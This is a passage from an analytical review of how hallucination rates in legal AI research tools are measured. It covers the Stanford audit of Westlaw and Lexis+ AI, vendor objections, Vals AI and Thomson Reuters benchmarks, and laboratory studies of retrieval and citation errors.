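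In the answers the researchers graded, the Westlaw tool never cited a case with a red KeyCite flag, but it sometimes repeated what such a case said. After seeing this many times, they suspected that the software was dropping citations to overruled cases. Thomson Reuters had published too little about the system for them to confirm this.

### Did longer answers cause Westlaw's higher rate?

*Hallucination-Free?* gives longer answers as one reason for Westlaw's higher hallucination rate. Across all 202 questions, Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219, a difference that could account for a little over half of the gap between their rates. Comparing the rates among responsive answers is a better test, since a refusal contains no statements of law to get wrong.

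Lexis+ AI hallucinated in 20.6% of its responsive answers. If those answers had been as long as Westlaw's, with errors at the same rate per word, the expected share would have been

1 − (1 − 0.206)^(350/219) ≈ 31%.

The actual share for Westlaw was about 44%, so length accounts for about 10 of the 23 points between the two tools. For length to explain the whole gap, Westlaw's answers would have had to average about 545 words.

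This calculation assumes that errors are independent, that the number of claims per word is constant, and that the two tools answered equally difficult questions. None of these assumptions is exactly true. If errors cluster, as they probably do, many of the extra errors would fall in answers that were already wrong, and length would explain less. If Westlaw's answers made more claims per word, length would explain more.

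Ask Practical Law AI doesn't fit any explanation based mainly on length. Its answers were the shortest, at 175 words. The formula predicts a rate of about 17% for that length, but the actual rate was 46%.

### The dispute over access

The first version of the audit, released on May 23, 2024, did not include Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. It compared Lexis+ AI, a general legal research tool, with Ask Practical Law AI, which can't search case law. The researchers acknowledged that Ask Practical Law AI was more limited and explained that Thomson Reuters had refused them access to AI-Assisted Research.

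Critics called the comparison unfair. LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) noted that the paper twice quoted a Thomson Reuters executive's remark that retrieval reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero", without saying that the remark was about the product it had not tested. In context, the executive was also talking mostly about made-up cases and statutes. Greg Lambert, who manages research services at the law firm Jackson Walker, tried one of the paper's most striking examples on the Westlaw tool. The question was why Justice Ginsburg had dissented in *Obergefell*, the same-sex marriage case. She had not dissented, and the Westlaw tool correctly pointed this out, while Ask Practical Law AI had gone along with the mistake. (The researchers had run that question before they preregistered the test, so it never counted in their figures.)

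Thomson Reuters responded that Stanford had used Ask Practical Law AI for an unintended purpose and that AI-Assisted Research was "the right tool for this work", according to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024). It also gave the researchers access to AI-Assisted Research. Daniel Ho, the Stanford law professor who led the project, told LawSites that the company had turned down three requests for access, and that the refusals illustrated how little transparency there was in the field.

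LexisNexis disputed the study too, but used its results in marketing. LexisNexis' *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* advertised that the company's product was accurate more than three times as often as its competitor's.

The new results came out on May 30, a week after the first ones. The tool that Thomson Reuters had asked the researchers to test gave more than twice as many accurate answers as Ask Practical Law AI, but it also hallucinated on nearly twice as many questions. A week was a short time to run and grade 202 long answers, but the researchers rechecked every answer they had marked as hallucinated, for all the tools, and the results hardly changed. One critic of the first version called the updated research "rigorous and insightful" in 3 Geeks and Law Blog's *Reflections on the Stanford HAI Report on Legal AI Research Tools* (2024).

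### The vendors' objections

After the second round, Westlaw's Dahn wrote that the results "differ dramatically" from those of the company's internal tests, which had produced its 90% accuracy figure. Thomson Reuters had used hundreds of real research questions in those tests. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior one settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the audit's error rate was higher because it included types of question that customers rarely or never ask.

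The researchers replied that they had chosen hard questions on purpose, partly because lawyers need research most when the law is unsettled or changing.

The article's counts for each type of question allow a rough check of Dahn's explanation. Suppose that lawyers never ask for simple facts about a case (its year, author or citation), start from a false premise, type in bar exam problems, or ask how one old Supreme Court case treated another. Excluding those questions, and those with irrelevant text in front, leaves 100. The Westlaw tool hallucinated on 41 of them, compared with 33% of the full set. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 14. On the 30 simplest of the 100, which ask for a well-known rule or the definition of a doctrine, the Westlaw tool hallucinated on 12 and Lexis+ AI on one.

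So the unusual question types do not explain Westlaw's result. The remaining questions may still be harder than the ones customers ask, since many involve disagreements between circuits, but a different grading standard seems a more likely explanation. The audit failed a whole answer for one false statement, so a 350-word answer that stated the rule correctly could fail for misdescribing one case. Thomson Reuters did not say whether its graders would have called that answer accurate.

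In a later post, Dahn argued that such errors do little harm. He distinguished answers that are entirely wrong from correct answers that contain a wrong reference or a wrong statement. Errors in correct answers are easy to notice, he wrote, because the researcher will read the cited cases or see that one paragraph contradicts the others. He wrote that entirely wrong answers were "quite rare" in the company's tests. He is right that a single rate combines errors of very different seriousness. But the *Robers* and *Arturo D.* answers did not contradict themselves, and his argument holds only if lawyers read the cited cases.

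By then, customers had asked the tool more than 1.5 million questions, according to the same post. If 10% of the answers were inaccurate, as the company's figure implies, the tool gave about 150,000 inaccurate answers.

LexisNexis raised different objections. Jeff Pfeifer, its chief product officer, told LawSites that the researchers had never contacted the company, that its own analysis had found a much lower hallucination rate, and that the study took "a wider position" than usual on what the word means. He added that the company valued the researchers' framework. His point about the definition is fair, and its breadth greatly affects the measured rates, but the researchers had published their definition in full, while the vendors' marketing often included none.

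Neither company released its test questions or grades with these figures, so outsiders could not check them. In a column by Lerner for Law360 Pulse, a news service that LexisNexis owns, Ho said companies have a responsibility to provide evidence for claims that a system does not hallucinate. He worried about a "race to the bottom" in which the vendor with the most grandiose claims would win the market. Lambert said in the same column that the first version may have damaged trust in academic testing, though he still wanted independent researchers to do such testing.

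Pfeifer also said that LexisNexis released a new version of Lexis+ AI in late April 2024, just after the researchers finished testing the old one, and that the new version fixed many of the problems. The researchers agree that their results don't cover it.

### What the audit can say about newer tools

The audit's percentages do not describe CoCounsel Legal or Lexis+ with Protégé, which run on much stronger language models. In an April 2026 review, LLRX concluded that the study does not seem to apply to the current products but is still valuable for showing why lawyers have to verify what these tools produce.

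The audit showed that in 2024 retrieval had not eliminated hallucinations from the leading products, and that sellers who said or implied otherwise were wrong. Its breakdown of causes also gives some idea of what to expect from newer tools. Westlaw's main problem was misreading cases, which a stronger model should do less often. A stronger model will not necessarily find the right case, although a tool that searches repeatedly has more chances to. These are inferences from old data, and only new tests can confirm them.

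Repeating the test with the same questions would be difficult. The researchers kept a random half of the dataset private so that developers could not train their models on it, but they had to enter every question into the vendors' systems, so the vendors may have records of them. The law has also changed. In April 2024, Ask Practical Law AI answered that people under domestic violence restraining orders can be barred from buying guns in the Fifth Circuit. The graders marked this wrong because that circuit's appeals court had struck down the federal ban on gun possession by such people. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 2024, so the same answer would now be right.

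*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a retest, but it looked at a different task. It evaluated the tools that Westlaw and LexisNexis sell for statutory surveys, which compare the law on one point across many states. Thomson Reuters had listed such comparisons as unsupported when it launched its first assistant in 2023. The study used LaborBench, a set of questions about state unemployment insurance requirements, and compared the tools' answers with a survey by attorneys at the US Department of Labor. Westlaw's tool was 58% accurate and Lexis+ AI 64%, both worse than a standard retrieval-augmented system.

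Afane and colleagues found both kinds of error that the 2024 audit described. Sometimes the tools failed to retrieve the relevant provision, and sometimes they confused related legal concepts or misread an exception. Missing a provision is especially damaging in a survey, because a tool that doesn't find a state's requirement may report that the state has none.

These percentages are not comparable to the audit's 42% and 65%, because the tasks and grading were different. The two studies are also not fully independent, because Ho is an author of both. But the newer study shows that nearly two years after the first, products from both companies still got more than a third of the answers wrong on at least one task they were marketed for.

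Law librarians have made smaller comparisons. At a meeting in February 2025, three librarians from large law firms compared how Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's tool and Vincent AI, from the legal research company vLex, had answered the same three questions. According to LawSites' *In AI Smackdown, Law Librarians Compare Legal AI Research Platforms* (2025), all three tools correctly stated how long a party has to seek a certain kind of early appeal in the Ninth Circuit.

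The second question was whether employees can sue under a California reproductive-loss leave law that had taken effect only a year earlier. Lexis+ AI and the Westlaw tool found no explicit right to sue. Vincent AI concluded that there was one, relying partly on a regulation the others had missed. Mark Gediman, one of the librarians, declined to say which answer was right. He said that the answers change a little each time, even on the same system.

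The third question was about the standard in California for appealing a decision on class certification (whether a lawsuit can go ahead on behalf of a group). All three tools gave the correct standard. But under California's "death knell" doctrine, a party has to appeal immediately if the court refuses to certify the class. Vincent AI highlighted this. The Westlaw tool included it in a list, where the librarian who tested the tool thought a reader might miss it. Lexis+ AI left it out.

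Three questions are far too few to rank the products, but the Lexis+ AI answer shows a kind of error that the Stanford audit could not have caught. A lawyer who relied on the answer could have missed the deadline to appeal. Because it stated the standard correctly, and the audit's graders counted partly correct answers as correct, they would have rated it accurate if its citations were sound.

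## Benchmarks that vendors join or run themselves

Thomson Reuters at first refused to let the Stanford researchers test its main research tool. Testers can avoid that problem by getting vendors to cooperate. The main study of this kind on legal research is *VLAIR*, which the evaluation company Vals AI published in October 2025. It tested four AI products, and all of them scored higher than a group of lawyers. But none of the products came from Thomson Reuters or LexisNexis, and the scores do not measure how often a product made up a case.

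### How Vals tested legal research

Law firms including Reed Smith, Paul Hastings and Paul Weiss supplied 200 questions typical of private practice, each with a reference answer and the sources an answer should cite. Vals later dropped one question because it named the wrong jurisdiction, a mistake that the lawyers and three of the four AI products identified.

In the first three weeks of July 2025, Vals put the questions to ChatGPT and research tools from three smaller legal companies, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. It asked each question at least three times but does not explain how it reduced the answers to one. Picking the best of three would raise a score. Lawyers at a US firm answered the same questions with any research tools they liked except generative AI.

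Vals had used software to grade its first legal study, in February 2025, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025). For legal research, it used lawyers and law librarians, who did not know which product had written which answer. At least two people graded each answer, and a third checked any score of zero. Accuracy made up 50% of the score and the quality of the cited sources 40%. The other 10% depended on whether a lawyer could pass the answer on to a colleague or client without changes.

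The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, the legal products scored 78% to 81%, ChatGPT 80% and the lawyers 71%. LawNext reported that the legal products did better on sources, averaging 76% to ChatGPT's 70%. ChatGPT searches the web by default, so its accuracy does not show that a model can do without retrieval. Vals did not test a model that had no access to outside sources.

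Most participants did much worse on questions about the law of more than one jurisdiction, where scores averaged 14 points lower. ChatGPT was the exception, with no drop. But there were only 14 of these questions. If we assume that scores on single questions typically differ from the average by 30 points, an average over 14 questions is uncertain by about 16 points either way.

Some of the mistakes resemble those in the Stanford audit. One question was whether California law gives a buyer any remedy if a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed broker. The lawyers recognized this as a question about selling securities and scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80% because they treated it as a real estate question, failed to find the right provisions, or both.

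The lawyers' lower average is hard to interpret. They got fewer zeros than the AI products but lost more marks for incomplete answers. When asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has authority over nonprofits, they gave the statutory definition and one court ruling without explaining the exceptions, and scored 18%. Vals thinks lawyers tend to write shorter answers, which may have left out points that the law firms expected. The lawyers averaged about 23 minutes per question, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) points out that they apparently had no supervising partner telling them to keep looking.

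### Why the scores are not fabrication rates

Graders gave each answer 0 to 3 points for accuracy, and an answer that reached the right conclusion with a minor error or omission still got 2, so a score of 80% does not mean that 20% of the answers were wrong. It would mean that 20% were imperfect if every imperfect answer had scored 0, and 60% if every one had scored 2. The true share is presumably somewhere in between, and some of the imperfect answers contained no false statement. Counsel Stack, for example, returned nothing for four questions because of technical faults. Graders also sometimes gave credit for very little. When ChatGPT told a user to look up campaign contribution limits elsewhere, it got an average of half a point "for unknown reasons", as Vals put it.

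The score for sources combines even more kinds of error. Full marks required citing the authorities in the reference answer, so this score partly measures omissions, which the Stanford audit did not try to measure. But an answer could lose the same number of points for inventing a case, for citing a real case that didn't support the answer, or for leaving a statement without a citation. The table applies Vals's published scale to five hypothetical answers, all clearly written, and compares the results with the audit's definition of a hallucination.

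| Imaginary answer | Vals score | Hallucinated under the audit's definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Minor legal error, expected sources cited | 83% | Yes |
| Law correct, some expected sources, one key point supported by an invented case | 73% | Yes |
| Law correct, some expected sources, one key point supported by a real but irrelevant case | 73% | Yes |
| Law correct, some expected sources, one minor point without a citation | 73% | No |
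| Law correct, no citations | 60% | No |

An answer with an invented case can therefore score higher than the lawyers' average of 69%, and higher than an answer that invents nothing.

Vals published no separate count of invented citations, and readers can't calculate one from the scores. If an answer with an invented case gets 1 point out of 3 for its sources, an average of 76% could mean that anywhere from none to 36% of the answers had one. The higher figure assumes that invented cases caused every lost point, which is far-fetched, but the published averages don't rule it out.

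The graders may also have missed some fabrications. Vals gave them reference answers so that they would not have to research the law, and removed links to the vendors' databases so that they could not identify the products. A grader who saw the expected authorities in an answer may not have looked up the other authorities it cited.

Each question also came with an instruction about where to look, such as "Search California primary law to answer this question," which made the search easier than it would be in practice. Vals added these instructions because some products let users filter by jurisdiction, and it acknowledges that the study may not have fully tested how well the products find sources. Tara Waters, a consultant who worked with Vals, told Artificial Lawyer that the study did not include research for court filings, the setting in which public chatbots have caused the most trouble.

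Participants have still advertised the scores as if they were error rates. In a press release, Alexi described its tool as 8% more likely than ChatGPT to cite valid primary law. Alexi seems to have compared the two products' scores for sources, which are average marks rather than probabilities.

### Who took part and who withdrew

Vals tests a product only with the vendor's approval and lets vendors withdraw before publication. Legal IT Insider's *Harvey and CoCounsel receive top scores* reported that vendors in the February 2025 study could see their results before deciding whether to withdraw, but that Vals would make any withdrawal public. LawNext's *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First-of-Its-Kind Benchmark Study* (2025) reported that LexisNexis withdrew Lexis+ AI after Vals had written up the results. The study covered tasks such as summarizing documents, and Vals left legal research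 for a separate report.

By October, none of the three largest sellers of AI legal research remained in the study. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis told LawNext that they had not opted in and gave no reason. vLex agreed to have its assistant, Vincent AI, tested but withdrew it before publication. Vals says that vendors who had signed up for legal research in the first study later chose not to be included, but does not name them.

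Withdrawals can raise a study's average even if no product improves. Suppose five products take a test and score 80%, 76%, 72%, 64% and 58%, for an average of 70%. If the vendors of the two weakest products see their scores and withdraw, the published average rises to 76%. If lawyers scored 69% on the same test, readers will also see only products that beat the lawyers, although two of the original five did not.

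Withdrawals are a reason to doubt general conclusions such as "AI is better than lawyers at legal research", but not Counsel Stack's result, because they don't change the scores of the products that remain. Choosing which tasks to enter can have a similar effect. Thomson Reuters entered CoCounsel in four of the seven tasks in the February study, and Vals AI's *CoCounsel* (2025) reports that it had the highest average score, 79.5%. None of the four was legal research, and an average over four chosen tasks isn't comparable to a rival's average over six.

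Vendors may withdraw from a benchmark for reasons other than poor results. A spokesperson for vLex told LawNext that the benchmark was not designed for enterprise AI tools. Artificial Lawyer reported that at least one large vendor had taken part and then kept its results private, and it suggested other possible motives. Some vendors complain that three months between test and publication is too long for products that change quickly. A market leader also has more to lose than a startup, since trailing a small competitor by a single point would be embarrassing.

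The complaint about delay is fair, but the delay affected the companies that stayed just as much. vLex's objection is harder to assess without knowing which features the test left out. Vals submitted each question on its own, without follow-ups or the products' special workflows, which could put a more elaborate product at a disadvantage. vLex had publicized its results from the first study in *Vincent AI Meets or Exceeds Human Benchmarks in Legal GenAI Benchmarking Study*.

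There are still reasons to ask for vendors' consent. Vendors can help testers set up a product properly, so that a low score doesn't just reflect misuse, and they can provide the automated access that makes it practical to ask 200 questions several times. But testers don't have to let vendors decide on publication after seeing their scores. They could get the same technical help from vendors that agreed to publication in advance, though fewer vendors would probably take part.

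Vals also discloses that it has a customer relationship with one or more participants. Blind grading limits how much that could influence the scores, but it doesn't prevent influence on the choice of questions or the weighting of criteria.

### CoCoBench

*Why Legal AI Needs a New Standard* (Alexander, 2026) describes CoCoBench, the benchmark Thomson Reuters built for CoCounsel Legal. More than 100 legal experts contributed to hundreds of tasks, each with supporting documents and a model answer that attorneys wrote and reviewed. The evaluation covers the finished work and the citations the system used along the way, including whether each source supports the claim it is cited for.

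*When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) reported results for 50 of these tasks in August. In one, a client has received an antitrust complaint and wants a memo on the claims and possible defenses. The system gets only the complaint and has to find the law itself. The company estimated that the tasks would take a lawyer six hours on average, and CoCounsel Legal finished each in under eight minutes. Experienced attorneys reviewed its work for correctness, completeness, readability and overall fitness for use. On nearly 40% of the tasks, they judged it stronger than the expert's reference answer.

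That result is impressive if it holds up, since many lawyers would be glad to have a memo in eight minutes that is sometimes better than an expert's. But Alexander does not explain how the company chose the 50 tasks or whether the reviewers knew which response came from the software. With so few tasks, the 40% has a margin of error of roughly 14 points. It also doesn't show how CoCounsel did on the other 60% of tasks, where its work could have been as good as the reference answer, slightly worse or unusable.

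CoCoBench classifies citations in more detail than the Stanford audit does. It separates properly supported claims from those that lack a citation, rest on incorrect reasoning, cite a fabricated authority or cite the wrong source. It also grades misattributions by severity, distinguishing claims whose cited passage partly supports a reasonable inference from claims whose support is in a different authority. Like the Stanford researchers, Alexander considers misattribution potentially more dangerous than fabrication.

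Neither of Alexander's posts gives a rate for any of these categories, although the August post refers readers to a technical article for more detail. Automated checks examine the citations in every run, so the company presumably has the counts. If it published them for the 50 tasks, along with the number of claims and citations checked, readers would learn far more about fabrication than they can from the comparison with reference answers.

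Thomson Reuters came closer to measuring this in a test of Thomson, its own language model. *Thomson Reuters Built Its Own AI Model* (Hron and Schwarz, 2026) describes 53 research questions written by the company's experts. A language model extracted the claims from each answer and checked whether the cited sources supported them. The company reports that Thomson, with access to Westlaw and other Thomson Reuters content, did better on this measure than leading models that searched the open web. But because Thomson searched different documents from the other models, its advantage may come entirely from the documents. The company also tested Thomson in an experimental setup, not in CoCounsel Legal, where it planned to use the model first for bulk document review.

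### Figures from other vendors

LexisNexis has published less. Its chief AI officer wrote in November 2026, in WebWire's *Legal AI in 2027*, that firms should ask how many unsupported or inapplicable authorities get through, and that a headline accuracy score can hide the answer. The officer gave no such number for Lexis+ with Protégé, but reported that a new way of searching, by individual points of law as well as whole cases, raised "answer usefulness" by about 10 percentage points in an internal test. The statement doesn't include the starting score, the number of questions or a definition of usefulness, so the figure is of little help in estimating how often the product makes errors.

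In *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?*, Clio, which bought vLex in 2025, relies instead on a randomized trial of Vincent AI that outside researchers ran with law students as the users.

Harvey, a legal AI company that sells mainly to large law firms, has built deliberately hard benchmarks. Toulme (2026) explains in *Introducing BigLaw Bench* that for one of them, Harvey selected case law problems that leading models could not solve even with web search. Readers can infer almost nothing about a model's failure rate on ordinary questions from its failure rate on these problems.

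In May 2026 Harvey released its Legal Agent Benchmark, a set of more than 1,200 long tasks with about 75,000 grading criteria. *Harvey Unveils Initial Results of Legal AI Benchmark LAB* (Baruo, 2026) reports that the best models completed fewer than 10% of the tasks when they had to meet every criterion. Two months later, Hron and Schwarz published scores on the same benchmark of 0.869 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.857 for Thomson. They do not explain how they calculated these scores, but partial credit would account for most of the gap. Tasks average about 60 criteria, and a model with an independent 96% chance of meeting each one would complete about 9% of the tasks (0.96⁶⁰).

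Vals AI has since moved to all-or-nothing scoring as well. Its newer benchmark, *Legal Research Bench* (2026), gives language models tools for searching case law and the web, and a language model grades the answers. An answer passes only if it contains everything the lawyers who wrote the question considered essential, about nine items on average. Vals says that a partly correct answer can be more dangerous than a wrong one because it may seem sound while omitting a critical point, and that a partial-credit score above 80% can hide such an omission.

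As of November 5, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest pass rate, 55.8%, and three other models were at 55.3%. The scores fit a set of 208 questions, which would put the leader ahead by one question. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 80% accuracy that ChatGPT scored in 2025, because the newer questions are different and a single missing item now fails the whole answer. Across all 91 models, the average pass rate was 28.4%. It fell to 20.7% on questions that required reconciling several authorities, such as conflicting precedents or the laws of different states. The benchmark does not include any of the legal research products on sale, so it doesn't measure how much their databases and citators would help.

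## Laboratory experiments on retrieval and generation

When the Stanford researchers found an error in Lexis+ AI or the Westlaw tool, they often had to guess whether the search or the language model had caused it. Researchers who build their own system can test this directly. They can give two models the same passages, or give one model the passages from two different searches, and compare the answers. They can also remove the search and measure how often the model errs without it, which gives a baseline for what retrieval adds. The drawback is that these systems are much simpler than the products lawyers buy.

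### Citing from memory

The range of 58% to 82% for general-purpose chatbots comes from a 2024 study by Dahl and colleagues. In one of its tasks, a model received the citation and year of a case and had to state the main holding. The researchers compared two answers from the same model and counted a hallucination when they conflicted. They did not check the answers against the case, so a model that made the same mistake twice would pass. Liu and colleagues later checked 300 of these answers in Westlaw. The original method had passed 115 of the 300, but they could confirm only 42.

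Liu and colleagues also ran their own drafting experiment. They gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 tasks, which they had reconstructed from court filings that contained AI-generated citations. One task was to write an objection, with supporting cases, for a plaintiff whom a judge had refused to excuse from court fees. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations. The researchers looked these up in Westlaw and CourtListener, a free database, and counted only non-existent and mismatched ones as hallucinated.

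The GPT-3.5 models got about 25% of their citations wrong. The GPT-4o models of mid-2024 had the lowest error rate, 1.23%, but the rate rose again to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. If errors are independent, a brief with ten citations has about a 12% chance of containing at least one wrong citation at an error rate of 1.23%, and a 49% chance at 6.57%.

Newer models also cited more cases per document than GPT-3.5 did, and the cases were less famous. But obscurity alone probably doesn't explain the increase, because the GPT-4o models cited the least famous cases.

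The paper does not report whether the models could search the web. An earlier version by Liu and colleagues lists most of the models by dated names such as "gpt-5.1-2025-11-13", which developers use to call a fixed version of a model from their own software. A model called this way normally searches only if the developer adds a search tool, so search was probably off. Error rates may have been different on the ChatGPT website, which can search.

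Reported hallucination rates also depend on the database used to check citations. About 10% of the citations that Liu and colleagues extracted from real appellate briefs were missing from CourtListener, so a researcher who used only that database could have mistaken many real cases for fabrications. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) kept the models' answers fixed, changed only the database, and found that the reported hallucination rate changed.

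The models in the drafting experiment could choose which cases to cite. *LegalCiteBench* (2026) tests whether closed-book models can recover particular citations, and no model scored above 7 out of 100. Most gave misleading answers more than 94% of the time. Telling them to abstain when unsure reduced fabrication but did not produce more correct answers. A model can therefore look fairly reliable when it is free to cite cases it remembers, but perform very poorly when it has to supply a particular citation.

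*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models, including the newest, on Thai statutes. Working from memory, Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections without inventing any, and GPT-6.1 Terra invented 0.2% of the sections it cited. These rates are much lower than those for American cases, but the tasks are not equally hard. Sections of a code are usually numbered consecutively, so a model that knows roughly how long the code is can guess a number and nearly always name a real section.

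A citation to a real law may still point to the wrong section. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) classified 5,140 citations from 15 models and found that 1.6% were to laws that did not exist, while 45.2% were to real laws that did not support the claim. The share of correct citations ranged from 90.3% for GPT-5.4 to 23.1% for the weakest model. Models also seem to recall cases less reliably than statutes. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), a law graduate judged 66.9% of the models' references to precedents to be hallucinated, compared with 14.8% of references to laws.

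### Two searches and four models

Das and colleagues built eight retrieval systems by combining two search methods with four models. One search method, BM25, ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. The other, E5, compares embeddings. The models were Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral 8x7B, which anyone can download, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5. (The researchers label GPT-4o "GPT-4".)

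The systems answered 149 questions in English about the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and 168 in French about Luxembourg's civil code. GPT-4 had generated the questions from the two texts, and a legal expert had reviewed them. For each question, the model received the ten highest-ranked passages, each about 600 tokens (words or parts of words). Software then split the answers into claims and looked for support for them. Later, another legal expert wrote 142 new questions, half on each text, for six of the systems.

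The table gives the claim-level rates ("claims") and answer-level rates ("answers") in percent.

| System | GDPR, claims | GDPR, answers | GDPR, answers to expert's questions | Civil code, claims | Civil code, answers | Civil code, answers to expert's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, BM25 | 4.6 | 29.5 | 42.3 | 17.9 | 45.8 | 40.8 |
| Llama, E5 | 9.5 | 48.3 | 25.4 | 11.2 | 32.1 | 33.8 |
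| Mixtral, BM25 | 3.4 | 20.1 | not tested | 16.4 | 41.1 | not tested |
| Mixtral, E5 | 4.7 | 21.5 | not tested | 4.7 | 13.7 | not tested |
| GPT-4o, BM25 | 2.9 | 30.9 | 18.3 | 4.1 | 15.5 | 9.9 |
| GPT-4o, E5 | 3.0 | 20.1 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| GPT-5, BM25 | 1.5 | 20.1 | 22.5 | 1.2 | 8.3 | 33.8 |
| GPT-5, E5 | 5.6 | 36.2 | 18.3 | 4.9 | 22.0 | 25.4 |

On the generated questions, GPT-5 gave fewer faulty answers with BM25, while GPT-4o gave fewer with E5. For GPT-4o on the GDPR, the difference is mostly due to answer length. Its rates of faulty claims were almost the same with both searches, but it made 13.5 claims per answer with BM25 and only 6.9 with E5, so each E5 answer had fewer chances for errors.

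Length can't explain the result for GPT-5, whose answers were also shorter with E5 but failed more often. Results in a companion paper, *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026), suggest that GPT-5 may have relied more on memory because E5 found poorer passages. On the GDPR, the passages from BM25 supported 86% of the points in the reference answers, while those from E5 supported 65%. With E5, the share of GPT-5's claims that were right but had no support in the passages rose from 1.6% to 8.6%, and the share with no support anywhere rose from 1.5% to 5.6%.

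The reversal disappeared on the expert's questions, where all three models had fewer faulty answers with E5 on both texts, though some of the differences are small. GPT-5 with BM25 went from 8.3% faulty answers on the civil code, the best result, to 33.8%. One possible explanation is that GPT-4 reused the law's wording when it generated the original questions, which would help a search that matches words. A lawyer writing from scratch might use different words. This is a guess, because Das and colleagues did not publish how well each search did on the new questions.

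They conclude that the main trends carried over to the expert's questions. Llama's poor results broadly did, but the best choice of search method and GPT-5's lead over GPT-4o with BM25 did not.

Errors also clustered in some of the answers from systems weaker than GPT-5 with BM25. Llama with BM25 made 154 hallucinated claims about the civil code. If these had been spread at random, about 101 of the 168 answers would have contained at least one, but only 77 did.

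Questions with a false premise were especially difficult. One such premise was that the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. The generated set had only 13 of these questions, too few for firm conclusions, although Mixtral with BM25 failed all five on the civil code. On the expert's GDPR questions, all six systems failed more often when the premise was false than on general research questions. GPT-4o with E5 gave no faulty answers to the general questions but failed three of the 26 with a false premise. The experiment had no closed-book condition, so it can't show whether retrieval made these questions harder, as results from the Stanford audit suggested it might.

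The researchers also may not have held everything else fixed. The share of the reference answer that the retrieved passages support should depend on the search, not on the model that receives them. For BM25 on the civil code, however, the companion paper gives about 65% in the runs with Llama and Mixtral and 91% in those with the two GPT models. It does not explain the difference. If Llama and Mixtral received worse passages, the search accounts for part of their high hallucination rates with BM25 on the civil code. The E5 figures have no such gap, so they allow a fairer comparison of the models.

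### Why some "strict" rates are higher

Das and colleagues also published "strict" rates. They define the ordinary rate as counting claims that are either unsupported or contradicted, and the strict rate as counting only contradicted ones, so the strict rate should never be higher than the ordinary one. But for GPT-5 with BM25 on the civil code, the ordinary answer-level rate is 8.3% and the strict one is 16.6%. On the generated questions, the strict answer-level rate is higher in five of the 16 combinations of system and text.

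Their August paper doesn't comment on this, but the companion paper suggests a likely explanation. Its hallucination column contains the same numbers as the ordinary claim-level rate, but with a narrower definition in which a claim counts only if neither the reference answer nor any retrieved passage supports it. The strict rate apparently makes no exception for claims that a passage supports.

Suppose a model is asked how soon a company must report a data breach to the regulator. The GDPR requires this within 72 hours where feasible. If the model instead uses a passage about notifying the people affected, its answer may be that there is no fixed number of hours. This could count toward the strict rate because it contradicts the reference answer, but it would not count toward the ordinary rate because a retrieved passage supports it.

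This definition also makes the ordinary rates look better than a lawyer might expect. Of the claims GPT-5 made with BM25 on the GDPR, 49.6% matched the reference answer and 1.5% had no support anywhere. The other 48.9% were not in the reference answer but were supported by a retrieved passage. Most of these are probably accurate extra details, since the answers averaged 18 claims. Some may be faithful summaries of rules that don't apply, which would have counted as misgrounded in the Stanford audit.

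Another problem with the strict rates is that the checking software was poor at recognizing contradictions. Das and colleagues compared its labels with a legal expert's on a sample of GDPR claims. The software found one of the seven real contradictions and wrongly flagged about 37 other claims. On the civil code, it found eight of 24 and wrongly flagged 25 other claims. The strict rates are therefore weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that GPT-5 contradicts its sources less often than GPT-4o does.

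### A test by a company that sells search models

Butler and Butler (2026), in *Legal RAG Bench*, found a larger effect from the choice of search. They work for Isaacus, which sells Kanon 2, one of the three embedding models they tested. Their collection was 4,876 passages from a criminal law handbook for judges in Victoria, Australia. They wrote 100 difficult questions and paired each embedding model with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They counted an answer as a hallucination if the retrieved passages did not support it, even if it was true.

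| Search model | Found the key passage | Gemini correct | Gemini hallucinated | GPT-5.2 correct | GPT-5.2 hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kanon 2 | 86% | 95% | 5% | 93% | 3% |
| OpenAI's | 52% | 77% | 4% | 76% | 13% |
| Google's | 53% | 75% | 8% | 73% | 18% |

Changing the search altered the share of correct answers by up to 20 percentage points, while changing the model altered it by one or two. Butler and Butler conclude that retrieval failures cause most hallucinations in legal RAG systems. Their data fit that conclusion for GPT-5.2, which seems to have hallucinated more when the passages were poor. But Gemini's hallucination rate barely changed between the best search and OpenAI's, even though OpenAI's missed the key passage about half the time.

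The company had an interest in this result, and the design may have favored its product. The questions were deliberately worded differently from the passages that answered them, which suits a search model trained on legal language. GPT-5.2 graded the answers, including its own, although the researchers report it was 99% accurate in an internal check. They released their data and code, so others can repeat the test with a different search model.

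### The same model with and without a search

Unlike these two experiments, the legal part of HalluHard, by Fan and colleagues, tested language models with and without search, in this case a general web search. Fan and colleagues took most of the questions from the Stanford audit and added 50 based on past California bar exams. Each conversation began with one of these questions, and another language model asked two follow-up questions. Software checked a sample of the cited claims in each answer.

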